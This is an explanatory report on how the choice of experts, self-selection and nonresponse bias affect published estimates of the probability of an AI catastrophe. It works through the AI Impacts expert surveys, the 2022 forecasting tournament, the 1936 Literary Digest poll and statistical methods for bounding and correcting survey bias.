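# Expert selection, self-selection and nonresponse bias in estimates of AI catastrophe probability

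## Why the estimate depends on who is asked

In this report, an AI catastrophe means human extinction, or a comparably severe and permanent loss, caused by AI. It has never happened, so there is no frequency to count. Published estimates of its probability come from asking people for their opinions and summarizing the answers as one number, which differs enormously from group to group.

Median estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe differ by a factor of more than sixty depending on the group surveyed. Superforecasters, people with a record of high measured accuracy on earlier, mostly short-range questions, gave a median of about 0.4% in the 2022 tournament described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed people who publish at leading AI venues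 and found a median of 5%. In a February 2026 poll, people attending a summit on existential risk gave a median of 25%, which the organizers published as *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*.

Differences between the questions account for some of that. Superforecasters estimated the chance of extinction by 2100, which the tournament defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive, according to Hadshar's summary of its results. The AI authors' question also counted "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity and set no deadline. The safety leaders' question covered extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 and did not name AI as the cause. Estimates also depend on how fast AI is assumed to progress. In mid-2026 a standing panel of experts estimated the chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting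 Major Risks from AI* gives the same experts' median as 2% if AI progresses slowly and 10% if it progresses fast.

Question wording can't fully explain the differences between estimates. In the 2022 tournament, AI experts and superforecasters answered the same extinction question, and the experts' estimate was 3%, about eight times the superforecasters'.

### From one opinion to a published figure

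A software engineer who trains AI models for a bank might think the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. Whether her opinion affects a headline depends on several decisions, most of which she will never hear about.

Researchers have to define a survey's target population, the group whose opinions it is meant to describe. If they define an "AI expert" as someone with a recent paper at a major conference, they exclude engineers who build AI systems but don't publish. Careful polling can't correct this error, because it lies in the definition. A town council makes the same mistake when it wants to know what cyclists think of a new junction but counts only members of the racing club as cyclists.

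The sampling frame is the list of names a survey invites people from, and it never quite matches the target population. Statisticians call the mismatch coverage error. A school that surveys parents by email misses those who never gave an address, which biases the result only if those parents think differently from the rest. If the engineer had once published a paper under an old university address, she would belong to the population, but the survey still couldn't reach her.

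Some surveys invite everyone on a list, and others invite a random sample of it. Sampling introduces error because the people picked may differ by chance from the full list. For example, a teacher who asks five random pupils out of thirty about homework may happen to pick the three who hate it. The margin of error printed beside a poll usually covers only this sampling error.

The engineer then has to decide whether to answer. She is busy and finds the subject faintly silly, so she deletes the email. Nonresponse makes the sample smaller, and it also causes nonresponse bias if the people who answer hold different opinions from those who don't. Restaurant comment cards have this problem because delighted and furious customers are more likely to fill them in. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, 15% of the people with working addresses took part, so nonresponse could have biased the results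 considerably, whether or not it did.

Nonresponse is one form of self-selection, which means entering a field, an event or a sample for reasons connected with the opinion being measured. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed 89 people at a Harvard talk built around a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. After the talk, their median probability of extinction or severe disempowerment, if AI development continues unimpeded, was 70%. Even if everyone in the room had filled in the form, the result would be weak evidence of opinion at Harvard as a whole, because the respondents had chosen to spend an evening on the subject and had just heard the talk.

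If the engineer does open the survey, she may still skip the extinction question or give up halfway. This is item nonresponse, which also occurs when patients complete a clinic form but leave out their weekly drinking. If she answers, the form of the question can affect her estimate, which is measurement error. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of extinction risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked. Limited answer choices can cause a milder error, as when a shopper calls a price "reasonable" because the only other option is "outrageous".

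Finally, an analyst combines the answers into one figure, perhaps giving some people more weight to make up for the missing ones. Bad weights produce adjustment error. For example, a shop that counts its weekday customers double to make up for a quiet Tuesday will misjudge who its customers are if Tuesday's were all pensioners.

An expert's estimate can also change when others report it. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes an Anthropic researcher who put the chance that AI kills everyone at over 10% "within the next decade", but a few lines later gives the date as 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports the estimate of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as a 25% chance of human extinction. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, reports it as a 10% to 25% chance of a "catastrophic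 outcome", which might leave most people alive.

Selection and nonresponse errors can be large even when the sample is big. The standard example is the *Literary Digest* poll of the 1936 American presidential election. The magazine mailed 10 million ballots, mostly to names from telephone directories and car registrations, and got 2.4 million back. The returned ballots pointed to a comfortable win for Alf Landon, but Franklin Roosevelt won in a landslide. Bit by Bit's *Representation*, a textbook treatment of the episode, attributes the error to both the list, which leaned towards the wealthy, and the replies, which leaned towards Landon. Lusinchi (2012), in *"President" Landon and the 1936 Literary Digest Poll*, estimated the contribution of each using a Gallup poll from the following year that had asked people whether they received a ballot and returned it. Roosevelt took 62.5% of the two-party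 vote, but his share was about 56.6% among everyone on the mailing list and 42.9% among those who replied. By this estimate, the list accounted for about 5.9 points of the error and nonresponse for the other 13.7.

That split is less precise than its decimal places suggest. Far more people in the Gallup poll claimed to have returned a ballot than had actually done so, and Lusinchi had to reweight the data to correct for this. An earlier rough calculation from the same poll, by the political scientist Peverill Squire, reversed the order, attributing 11 points to the list and 7 to nonresponse. In both analyses, the *Digest* would have picked the right winner if everyone on its list had replied.

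The 2.4 million replies did not protect against bias. Bit by Bit's *The total survey error framework* separates bias, the amount by which repeated surveys all miss in the same direction, from variance, the random scatter between them. Adding respondents reduces variance, but it does not reduce bias if they enter the sample in the same way.

### Median and mean

Whether a survey reports the mean or the median matters because answers about catastrophe are badly skewed, with most people giving small numbers and a few giving very large ones. If five respondents answer 0.5%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 60%, the median, or middle answer, is 5%. The mean is 15.3%, which is higher than four of the five answers. If the last respondent says 99% instead of 60%, the mean rises to 23.1% and the median stays at 5%.

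Now let one of them ignore the survey.

| Who answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 5% | 15.3% |
| All but the 0.5% respondent | 7.5% | 19% |
| All but the 60% respondent | 3% | 4.1% |

Losing the most worried person cuts the mean by almost three quarters. The median changes less when one person is missing, but it can shift a lot if many people on the same side of it are missing.

Real data look much like the toy case. In Grace and colleagues, the median is 5% and the mean is 16.2%. The discussion under *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* gives a more extreme example from the 2022 tournament (XPT). For AI extinction by 2030, the superforecasters' median was one in a million and their highest answer was 10%. If all 80 superforecasters answered, that 10% answer alone would bring the mean to at least 0.125%, which is 1,250 times the median.

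Neither the median nor the mean is the one correct summary of a group's estimates. The median is the estimate of the person in the middle of the group. The mean is the probability you would assign if you knew that one respondent was right and thought each was equally likely to be that one. That is a decent reason to prefer the mean when a worried minority might know something the others don't, but it also means that one careless answer can dominate the result.

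### What a group believes and how likely the event is

Suppose a survey defined "expert" sensibly, had a complete list of the people who met the definition, and received honest answers from all of them to every question. If the median estimate were 5%, we would know what the group believes, but not whether the available evidence supports a 5% probability of AI catastrophe.

A poll can measure a group's opinion accurately and still be a poor guide to the actual risk. Polling every passenger on an airliner about the chance of engine trouble would give a perfect measurement of passenger opinion, but the mechanic who inspected the engine that morning would be a much better guide, despite being a highly biased sample of one. Similarly, showing that a poll of safety leaders over-represents worried people does not show that 25% is too high, because they may have gone into the field after seeing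 a real danger. It shows only that their answer cannot be used as an estimate of what everyone else thinks.

Using the group's opinion to estimate the probability of the event requires a further assumption, that the group's central answer to questions of this kind is close to the probability the evidence supports. One usual defense is that individual errors may fall in both directions and cancel, which would make the central answer of a large group more accurate than most of its members' answers. The other is that the group may have done well on similar questions before.

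Neither the cancelling of individual mistakes nor the forecasters' track records give strong grounds for trusting these estimates. Mistakes cancel only if they are reasonably independent, and people who read the same essays and anchor on the same few published figures tend to make similar mistakes. Grace and colleagues say that their respondents have no known skill at forecasting, and warn against treating the answers as a reliable guide to the truth. Superforecasters do have a track record, but mostly on questions that resolve within a couple of years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that experts and superforecasters did about equally well on the 38 tournament questions that had resolved by mid-2025, which gives no reason to prefer either group's view of the year 2100. Ezra Karger, who led the tournament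 research, told 80,000 Hours in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that nobody knows how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events and that the numbers could be high or low "relative to the truth".

Some critics dismiss these estimates. Shendruk calls such a figure "a hunch with a percent sign" and argues that combining many baseless numbers only makes one baseless number. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning AI researcher, gives 10% to 20% and, in remarks that Scribner reports, says that anyone offering such a probability is making a wild guess. This criticism applies to treating the estimates as the probability of a catastrophe. They are still useful as a measure of opinion, because it is worth knowing whether a field's practitioners think their work might kill everyone, even if they are wrong. "Baseless" also seems too strong, since knowing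 how a technology works provides some evidence about how it could fail. Nobody can say how much evidence, though, and *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the tournament participants barely changed their estimates after trying to persuade one another for four months.

### Credal sets

If no group has shown that its estimate should be the one used, one option is to replace the single number with a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions that are all treated as admissible. The lower probability of an event is the smallest value that any distribution in the set assigns to it, and the upper probability is the largest.

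Suppose three geologists inspect a dam and estimate its chance of failing in the next fifty years at 1%, 4% and 20%. A manager with no grounds for dismissing any of them can keep all three estimates, which gives a lower probability of failure of 1% and an upper probability of 20%. The bounds for the dam holding are then 80% (100% minus 20%) and 99% (100% minus 1%). Many people who use this method also include every value between the lowest and highest estimates, which doesn't change the bounds.

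The average of the three estimates is 8.3%. Suppose a repair costs $5 million and would certainly prevent a failure that would cost $100 million. Repairing is then worthwhile whenever the chance of failure is above 5%, so a manager who used the average would repair. But two of the three geologists think the repair is a waste of money, and the case for it rests entirely on the third. The average also depends on how many geologists hold each view. If the manager invites three more who all say 1%, perhaps because they trained in the same department, the average falls to 4.7% and the manager would no longer repair, though nobody has learned anything new about the dam. The bounds of the credal set stay at 1% and 20%.

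When the bounds fall on either side of 5%, the credal set does not settle the manager's decision, and the manager needs a further rule, such as preparing for the worst admissible case. The most extreme answers also set the bounds, so one newcomer who says 60% triples the upper probability. Including everyone quickly makes the set nearly useless. A commenter on the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* looked up the answers in the 2022 tournament, leaving out seven people who had answered exactly zero. Among the rest, the 5th percentile for extinction from AI by 2100 was about one in a million and the 95th was 37%. Anyone who wants a narrower set has to give reasons for leaving people out.

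## How far missing answers can move a result

Most people who receive a survey about AI don't answer it. In 2023 Grace and colleagues reached 18,459 working email addresses and got 2,778 responses, so about 85% of the people they contacted didn't respond. The resulting bias depends on both the nonresponse rate and how much nonrespondents' opinions differ from respondents', but the researchers know only the nonresponse rate.

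Suppose a share r of the people invited respond, and their estimates average A. The others would have averaged B. The average for everybody is then rA + (1 − r)B, and the bias is the gap between the published figure and that one:

bias = A − [rA + (1 − r)B] = (1 − r)(A − B)

So the bias is the share of people who didn't respond, multiplied by the difference between the two groups' averages.

Every respondent in 2023 faced a question about the long run. It asked them to assume that machines will at some point do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% among five kinds of outcome for humanity. The worst of the five, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", got a mean of 9% and a median of 5%. (The mean of 16.2% given earlier belongs to a separate question on extinction or disempowerment, which only some respondents saw.)

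If the nonrespondents would have averaged 3%, the true mean is 0.15 × 9% + 0.85 × 3% = 3.9%, and the published figure is more than double that. If they would have averaged 9%, there is no bias, even though 85% of the answers are missing. If they would have averaged 15%, the true mean is 14.1%, and the published figure is too low. The 3% and 15% are invented, but the 2,778 answers cannot rule out either.

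This version of the identity treats people as fixed types, those who answer surveys and those who don't. Real people are less consistent. The software engineer who deletes the email on a busy Monday might have filled in the form on a quiet Friday. Statisticians therefore give each person a response propensity, p, which is the chance that this person answers this survey. People with high propensities then count for more in the results, and the bias becomes, to a close approximation,

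bias = Cov(p, y) / (average p)

where y is a person's estimate and Cov is the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together. Say half of a population gives 2% and answers a tenth of the time, and the other half gives 10% and answers a fifth of the time. The true mean is 6%. The respondents' mean is (0.1 × 2% + 0.2 × 10%) / 0.3, or about 7.3%. The covariance is 0.2 points and the average propensity is 0.15, which gives the same bias of about 1.3 points.

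The response rate appears only in the denominator, so a low rate magnifies bias only if answering is connected to opinion. The covariance can differ between questions, so one survey can be accurate about when AI will fold laundry and far off about whether it will kill everyone. Efforts to raise the response rate may also raise the covariance if the additional respondents are unusual.

The evidence from surveys with a known right answer fits this. As the US National Academies recount, Groves and Peytcheva compiled 59 specialized studies in 2008 and found very little correlation between a survey's nonresponse rate and its measured bias. Groves and others had found in 2006 that the two do not rise together in any simple way. A 15% response rate therefore doesn't prove that a survey is wrong, but it does mean that a fairly weak connection between worry and answering would be enough to make it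 wrong.

### Bounds that assume nothing

The share of nonrespondents who hold a given view must lie between 0% and 100%, which limits how far their missing answers can move a result. The economist Charles Manski and several co-authors built a method on that fact. It calculates the lowest possible share of the whole population that holds the view by assuming that no nonrespondents hold it, and the highest by assuming that all of them do.

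Of the 2023 respondents, 38% gave the extremely bad outcome a chance of at least 10%. With a response rate of 15%, they make up 0.15 × 38% = 5.7% of the people the survey reached. The true share could be anywhere from about 6%, if no nonrespondents agree with them, to about 91% (5.7% + 85%), if all of them do. These limits apply to the share of researchers who hold this view, not to the probability of the catastrophe.

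The width of the range always equals the nonresponse share, which is 85 percentage points here. Inviting another hundred thousand researchers and hearing from 15% of them would not change the width. Harris, Eckhardt and Goldfarb (2024), in *A Nonresponse Bias Correction using Nonrandom Followup*, note that worst-case ranges are often quite large even when the response rate is fairly high.

With 15 answers out of every 100 people surveyed, the true median could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, because the 85 who did not answer are a majority and could all have written 0% or all have written 100%. Worst-case bounds narrow that range only when more than half of the people respond. At a 60% response rate, for example, the true median must lie between the 17th and 83rd percentiles of the answers received.

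Both ends of these ranges are absurd, because they assume that the 85% of AI researchers who didn't reply all agree. But the ranges show how much of any narrower claim comes from the data and how much from an assumption about the people who didn't reply. At a 15% response rate, nearly all of it comes from the assumption, which therefore needs a good justification.

### How much likelier are worried people to answer?

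The simplest assumption to argue about is the selection ratio, k, which is the response rate of concerned people divided by that of unconcerned people. In a hypothetical group of 2,200 researchers, 400 are concerned and 1,800 are not. If 30% of the concerned researchers and 10% of the others respond to a survey, k is 3. The survey then gets answers from 120 concerned researchers and 180 unconcerned ones, so 40% of respondents are concerned, compared with 18% of the whole group.

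To work backwards from the survey, note that each unconcerned respondent stands for k times as many people as each concerned one. If s is the share of respondents who are concerned, then

true share = s / (s + k(1 − s))

If 40% of respondents are concerned (s = 40%) and concerned people are three times as likely to respond as unconcerned people (k = 3), the true share is 18%. If they are 1.5 times as likely to respond, the true share is 31%. If unconcerned people are instead 1.5 times as likely to respond, k is 1/1.5 and the true share is 50%.

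Those three ratios come from an argument on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site whose users include many people worried about AI. Katja Grace, the survey's lead author, posted *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* there in January 2024. A commenter called lilly replied that a 15% response rate made the results hard to trust. Lilly argued that many AI researchers don't seem very worried, so they may never have opened the survey, and that they would have answered differently from those who responded.

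AI safety researcher Paul Christiano estimated that if concerned researchers were three times as likely as others to respond, the true share giving at least a 10% chance of catastrophe would be about 20%, rather than the roughly 40% found in the survey. That would be a significant revision, though in his view no worse than the survey's other sources of error. But he found a ratio of 3 implausible, and said that even 2 would surprise him. The invitation had described the survey as about "progress in AI", so people knew little about its content when deciding whether to take part.

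He also pointed to what statisticians call the piranha problem. If something as indirect as a person's view of AI risk could double the response rate, many other traits ought to have effects that large too, and they can't all exist together. The largest differences in response rate that the survey team had found between groups, such as academics and people in industry, were a factor of about 1.5. He took that as his starting guess for the effect of views on AI risk, in either direction, so the reported 40% "might really be 30% or 50%", close to the 31% and 50% that the formula gives.

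Lilly conceded that the vague invitation was the right choice but did not accept the conclusion. Respondents probably earned less than nonrespondents, and were more likely to be young, academic and familiar with the earlier surveys. Several leading medical journals refuse to publish surveys with response rates below 60% or 65%. Grace asked what made lilly think AI researchers were unconcerned, and why that source was less biased than a survey. Lilly cited conversations with two computer science professors.

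Christiano has the stronger argument about the response rate. A cutoff of 60% would still leave a worst-case range 40 points wide, and the studies that Groves and Peytcheva collected suggest that such cutoffs separate good surveys from bad ones poorly. Two professors' impressions of their friends are also a much worse sample than 2,778 survey respondents. But lilly didn't need to defend a ratio of 3, because Christiano's own figure of 1.5 is enough to change the survey's most quoted number.

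In the 2023 survey, the median was 5%, and 57.8% of respondents gave the extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. The median for all researchers would be below 5% if fewer than half of them would give that much. By the formula, this happens when k exceeds 57.8 / 42.2, or about 1.37. So if people who give at least 5% are 40% likelier to respond than people who give less, the median for all researchers is below 5%.

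Selection in the other direction would have to be stronger to raise the median much. Since 38% of respondents gave at least 10%, the median would reach 10% only if people with estimates below 10% were about 1.6 times as likely to respond as everyone else.

It is harder to work out how far the median would fall, because the published article does not break down the answers below 5%. If everyone who would answer below 5% responds at the same rate, then at a ratio of 1.5 the population median is about 96% of the way up the ranking of those lower answers, which is probably only slightly below 5%. At a ratio of 3, it is about 73% of the way up.

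The article reports that 64% of respondents gave a chance above zero to both the extremely good and the extremely bad outcome, so at most 36% can have answered zero to the bad one. On the same assumption, the median could fall to zero only if the ratio were above about 1.9. The anonymized answers are public, and AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* comes with open-source code for analyzing them, so anyone can compute the exact figure for any ratio.

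Lusinchi's estimates for the 1936 *Literary Digest* poll, the best-known polling failure in history, imply that Landon's supporters on the mailing list were about 1.7 times as likely to reply as Roosevelt's. Squire's earlier estimates imply a smaller ratio. People in that poll knew they were sending back a vote for a candidate. People invited to a survey on "progress in AI" know much less about what they will be asked, so a ratio of 3 looks very high for the AI survey, but 1.4 is harder to rule out.

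A response ratio is also specific to a threshold. People who give a probability of 10% or more might be 1.5 times as likely to respond as everyone else, while the ratio at the 5% threshold is only 1.2, because willingness to respond may rise gradually with worry instead of jumping at one point. The formula is correct at any threshold, but a ratio justified at one can't be assumed to hold at another.

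### Why 2,778 answers can be worth 70

Christiano based part of his case on the usual size of correlations in other fields. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, shows exactly how a correlation of that kind turns into an error. Give everyone on the list a marker R, which is 1 if they responded and 0 if they didn't. The error in the respondents' average is then the covariance of R with opinion, divided by the response rate f. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)). Putting these together gives

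error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of opinion across the whole population, which is larger when people disagree more. ρ is the correlation between responding and opinion, which Meng calls the data defect correlation. The equation is an algebraic identity, so it holds for any survey, however people came to be in it, provided that those who answered gave their real opinions.

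At a 15% response rate, the middle term is 2.38. For a yes-or-no question that about 38% answer yes, σ is about 0.49. A data defect correlation of 0.05, too small to see on most scatter plots, therefore shifts the reported share by 0.05 × 2.38 × 0.49 = 0.058, or about 6 points. The share of researchers who give at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome would then be about 32%, not 38%.

The same equation gives the size of a random sample that would do equally well. A random sample of m people has an average squared error of σ²/m. Setting that equal to the square of the error above gives

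m = f / ((1 − f) × ρ²)

which is 0.176 / 0.0025, or about 70. The 2,778 answers would be worth about 70 answers from people picked at random, all of whom replied. A random poll of 70 typically misses by about 6 points, whereas the usual margin of error for 2,778 answers is about 2.

That last formula does not include the number of respondents. A survey that invited ten times as many people and had the same 15% response rate would still be only as accurate as 70 randomly sampled answers, if the correlation stayed the same. Its printed margin of error would shrink to well under a point, and readers would trust it more. Meng warns that more data can mislead people in this way by making them more confident in a wrong result.

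His own example is the 2016 American presidential election. From a large election study, he estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between taking part and reporting a vote for Donald Trump. Even a correlation that small makes answers from 2.3 million people, about 1% of eligible voters, only as accurate as those from a random sample of about 400. Random selection prevents this loss of accuracy by keeping the size of the correlation close to 1/√N, where N is the size of the population. For the 18,459 researchers in the AI survey, 1/√N is about 0.007, so a correlation of 0.05 would be roughly seven times what random selection typically produces.

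Selection ratios and data defect correlations describe the same thing on different scales. This table applies several ratios to the 2023 answers, each at the line named in the column. The correlations are for the 10% line.

| Selection ratio | Share giving at least 10% | Share giving at least 5% | Data defect correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1.5 (unconcerned likelier to respond) | 48% | 67% | −0.08 |
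| 1 (no selection) | 38% | 58% | 0 |
| 1.3 | 32% | 51% | 0.05 |
| 1.5 | 29% | 48% | 0.08 |
| 2 | 23% | 41% | 0.14 |
| 3 | 17% | 31% | 0.24 |

Christiano doubts a ratio of 3, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.24. It seems reasonable to doubt that a vaguely worded email could produce a correlation that large. A correlation of 0.08 is much easier to believe, but the survey did not measure the correlation directly.

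In the table, the claim that the typical AI researcher gives a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction already fails at a ratio of 1.5. Even at a ratio of 3, though, about one researcher in six gives at least a 10% chance.

### Weighting and late responders

Survey researchers have several methods for estimating nonresponse bias, but they can seldom check whether the methods work, because the truth about nonrespondents is usually unknown. *Selection in Surveys* (Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues, 2021) examines an exception, a survey that Norway's national statistics agency ran in the spring of 2020 on the labor market effects of the COVID-19 lockdown. The agency invited a random sample of 10,000 adults, most of them online, and 47.4% of the online group completed the survey. The researchers also had government records of earnings and employment for everyone invited, including those who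 never replied, so they could compare each method's estimate with the correct answer.

Participants and nonparticipants differed substantially. Careless or dishonest answers explained little of this difference, since 98% of answers about whether people had applied for unemployment benefits matched the records.

Weighting is the most common correction. If people in industry respond half as often as academics, the analyst counts each industry respondent twice. This removes the bias if, within each group, the people who responded have the same views, on average, as those who didn't. But if worried people were 1.5 times as likely as others to respond in both industry and academia, weighting would correct the mix of employers, but worried people would still be overrepresented.

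In Norway, adjusting for a rich set of personal characteristics did little to close the gap between participants and nonparticipants, and some widely used forms of weighting made the bias worse. Weighting has another weakness in surveys of AI researchers, because analysts can look up only traits such as employer, region, gender and citation count for people who never replied. Grace and colleagues found that most such traits have little to do with opinions about the outcome. Weights based on them will hardly change the result, and analysts can easily mistake this for evidence that the sample was representative.

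When economists address nonresponse bias, they mostly rely on assumptions of this kind. Dutz and colleagues reviewed survey-based papers published in five leading economics journals between 2015 and 2020 and found that nearly half did not discuss nonresponse bias.

Another approach compares people who answer at once with people who answer only after reminders. If reluctance to respond runs along a single scale, late responders fall between early responders and people who never reply, so an analyst can extend the trend to estimate how nonresponders would have answered. Harris and colleagues used this approach with surveys that asked undergraduates at the University of Wisconsin–Madison whether they intended to pursue a career in entrepreneurship. The response rate was about 16%. Among men, 37.5% of early responders and 36.3% of late responders said yes, compared with 16.6% and 17.9% among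 women.

Those drifts were little more than a point, but extending them to the 84% who never answered cuts the estimated gap between men and women from 20 points to 15. This correction assumes that reluctance and intentions have a particular bell-shaped relationship, and that people's answers don't change while the reminders go out. The second assumption could fail in a survey about AI if a dramatic product launch or a public warning came between the first email and the last.

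When a survey sends more than two notices, the analyst can partly test the correction by fitting the trend to the first two waves of answers and checking whether it predicts the later ones. In the Wisconsin data, it predicted them well. But the test includes none of the people who never answered, whose answers the correction is meant to estimate.

In the Norwegian survey, reminders and payments changed the mix of participants in opposite directions, which shouldn't happen if both just bring in people who are further along a single scale of reluctance. Dutz and colleagues concluded that there were two groups of nonparticipants, those who saw the invitation and turned it down and those who never noticed it. The two groups differed from the participants in opposite ways.

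The same could easily be true of AI researchers. One might miss the invitation in a full inbox, while another opens it, sees that the survey is about the future of AI, and deletes it because the subject seems silly. A reminder may turn the first into a late responder but won't affect the second. Late responders would then be a good guide to the people who missed the invitation but not to the skeptics, whose absence worries critics of these surveys.

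### Random payments and following up

Researchers can test for nonresponse bias without any records on nonrespondents by offering different payments to randomly chosen groups. The groups start out alike, so without nonresponse bias their average answers should agree apart from chance, even if they respond at different rates. If the answers differ by more than that, the payment must have changed which sort of people took part.

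In Norway, the offer was a chance of between 0% and 10% of winning a prepaid card worth about $110. Participation was 45.7% with no incentive and about 51.6% with the highest incentives, and the answers differed significantly between the groups. The people drawn in by the larger incentives differed even more from the nonparticipants than the people who would have taken part anyway, so the larger incentives increased the bias even though they raised the response rate.

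The Norwegian results are relevant to the forum argument, where Christiano had suggested that people's opinions have less effect on who takes part in a survey if they take it for the money. This may be true of AI researchers, but it can't be assumed. The Abdul Latif Jameel Poverty Action Lab, a research center that publishes guidelines for field experiments, had given the common advice that raising the response rate in a subsample and giving it more weight would reduce bias. It changed its guidance after seeing the Norwegian results.

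The test works only if the payment affects who answers but not what they answer. A generous reward might make people more careful, or more inclined to please whoever is paying, though Dutz and colleagues found no sign of this in their data. The test also gives no information about people who would not respond for any realistic payment. If the skeptics ignore the survey at both $0 and $100, the groups' answers will agree and the test will miss the bias.

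Small samples are another problem. To test whether payment raised the response rate, Grace and colleagues randomly offered $50 to one pilot group of about 1,000 researchers and nothing to another. The offer raised the rate substantially. But with about 150 answers from each group, a difference of less than roughly 11 percentage points in the share of concerned people would have been hard to tell from chance. They then also offered the money to the unpaid group, which would blur any later comparison.

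Detecting bias is easier than removing it. Dutz and colleagues tried existing methods that allow for hidden differences between participants and nonparticipants, but these gave either very wide ranges or estimates far from the truth. They then built a model with two separate causes of nonresponse, which used both the random payments and the timing of the reminders, and its estimates were closer to the truth. This is encouraging, but they designed the model after seeing how the other methods failed on the same survey, and it has not yet been shown to work on others.

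The approach that relies least on statistical modelling is also the most laborious. Researchers draw a random sample of the people who didn't respond and try to get answers from them by every acceptable means, such as phone calls, letters, larger payments or a request from a colleague. Those answers provide an estimate of B, the missing quantity in the identity at the start of this section. With 300 of them, researchers could estimate the share of nonrespondents who give at least a 10% chance of catastrophe to within about 6 percentage points, whereas the worst-case method allows any share from 0% to 100%.

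A follow-up sample works only if nearly everyone in it answers and repeated requests don't change their answers. If half of them still refuse, the worst-case range for the whole population is still about 42 points wide. If nine in ten answer, the range is under 9 points wide, plus some sampling error.

Those who run the follow-up also have to avoid favoring the people who are easiest to recruit. The US National Survey of Family Growth concentrated its last phase on a subset of the remaining cases. *Science and survey management* points out that it favored areas with many people still to reach and cases more likely to respond. That is a sensible way to get more interviews for the money, but it brings in the nonrespondents who most resemble the people already in the sample.

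On the forum, lilly suggested a similar design, which was to invite a random 4,000 researchers and offer them $100 each instead of offering everyone $50. Christiano agreed that a smaller, better-paid sample would be a good way to measure nonresponse bias. Grace replied that the team had tried $100 the year before and that "if anything it lowered the response rate", which lilly found hard to believe.

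A follow-up sample could be much smaller than 4,000. Rewards of $50 for 2,778 respondents come to about $139,000. For less than that, a team could pay 300 nonrespondents $400 each, although if payment doesn't persuade busy AI researchers to respond, most of the cost will come from phoning them.

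## The largest survey of machine-learning authors and its checks for bias

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) four times. The survey had 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in the newest round, held in 2024. The subtitle of AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes the 2024 respondents' expectations as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

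Most of the argument about bias concerns the 2023 round, the largest of the four. Grace and colleagues published it in a peer-reviewed journal in October 2025. That month Grace also answered the survey's critics in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which takes its figures mainly from the 2023 round and describes the other rounds as very similar.

### From 21,800 names to 2,778 answers

The team tried to reach everyone who had published in 2022 at any of five conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. They collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066. Of those addresses, 1,607 failed, which left 18,459. In total, 2,778 people answered at least one question.

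The usually quoted response rate of 15% counts only people with working addresses. The rate is 14% if it counts every address the team found, and 13% if it counts every name. The 13% figure is the right one for describing all authors at those venues, because it includes those whose addresses the team couldn't find. The difference is small here, but a survey with a worse list could inflate its response rate by leaving out everyone it failed to contact.

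A 15% response rate is respectable for a mailing of this size. AI Impacts cites a 2003 analysis of 199 surveys, in which the median response rate was 26%. Larger mailings had lower rates, with about 10% expected for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. A later University College London survey of AI researchers had a 4% response rate.

A single paper in 2022 was enough to qualify, so a student who helped with one experiment counts as much as the head of a laboratory, and an eminent researcher who published nothing that year doesn't count. Grace and colleagues found that seniority made little difference to estimates of extremely bad outcomes, so giving professors more weight would probably not change the result much. The choice of venues doesn't seem to matter much either. The 2022 round surveyed only NeurIPS and ICML authors, and only a random half of them because the team was sharing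 the addresses with another survey. In 2023, the 58% of respondents who had published at those two conferences held opinions very similar to those of the full sample.

### Four questions about extinction

Each respondent who finished the survey saw two questions that mentioned extinction. One was the five-outcome long-run question described earlier. The other was more direct, and the survey software randomly assigned each respondent one of its three versions.

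All three versions of the question began "What probability do you put on" and included the phrase "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In the general version, the cause was "future AI advances". In the control version, it was "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The dated version was the general one with "within the next 100 years" added.

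| Question | Answers | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long run: "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| General: future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Control: inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Dated: within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

Only about a quarter of respondents answered the question about the next hundred years because the rest received one of the other two versions. Some critics mistakenly concluded that the rest had skipped it. The small number of answers is a stronger objection to the 2022 round, in which 149 people answered the general version and 162 answered the control version. That year's 10% median comes from the control version.

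The median was 5% for the general version and 10% for the version about losing control of AI, but very few people would have to change their answers to produce that difference. The share giving at least 10% was 47% for the general version and 51% for the control version, a gap small enough to be chance in samples of this size. Because respondents favor round numbers and the two shares fall on either side of half, the medians are different round numbers. The gap also seems to be an accident or a mistake, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than extinction from AI of any kind.

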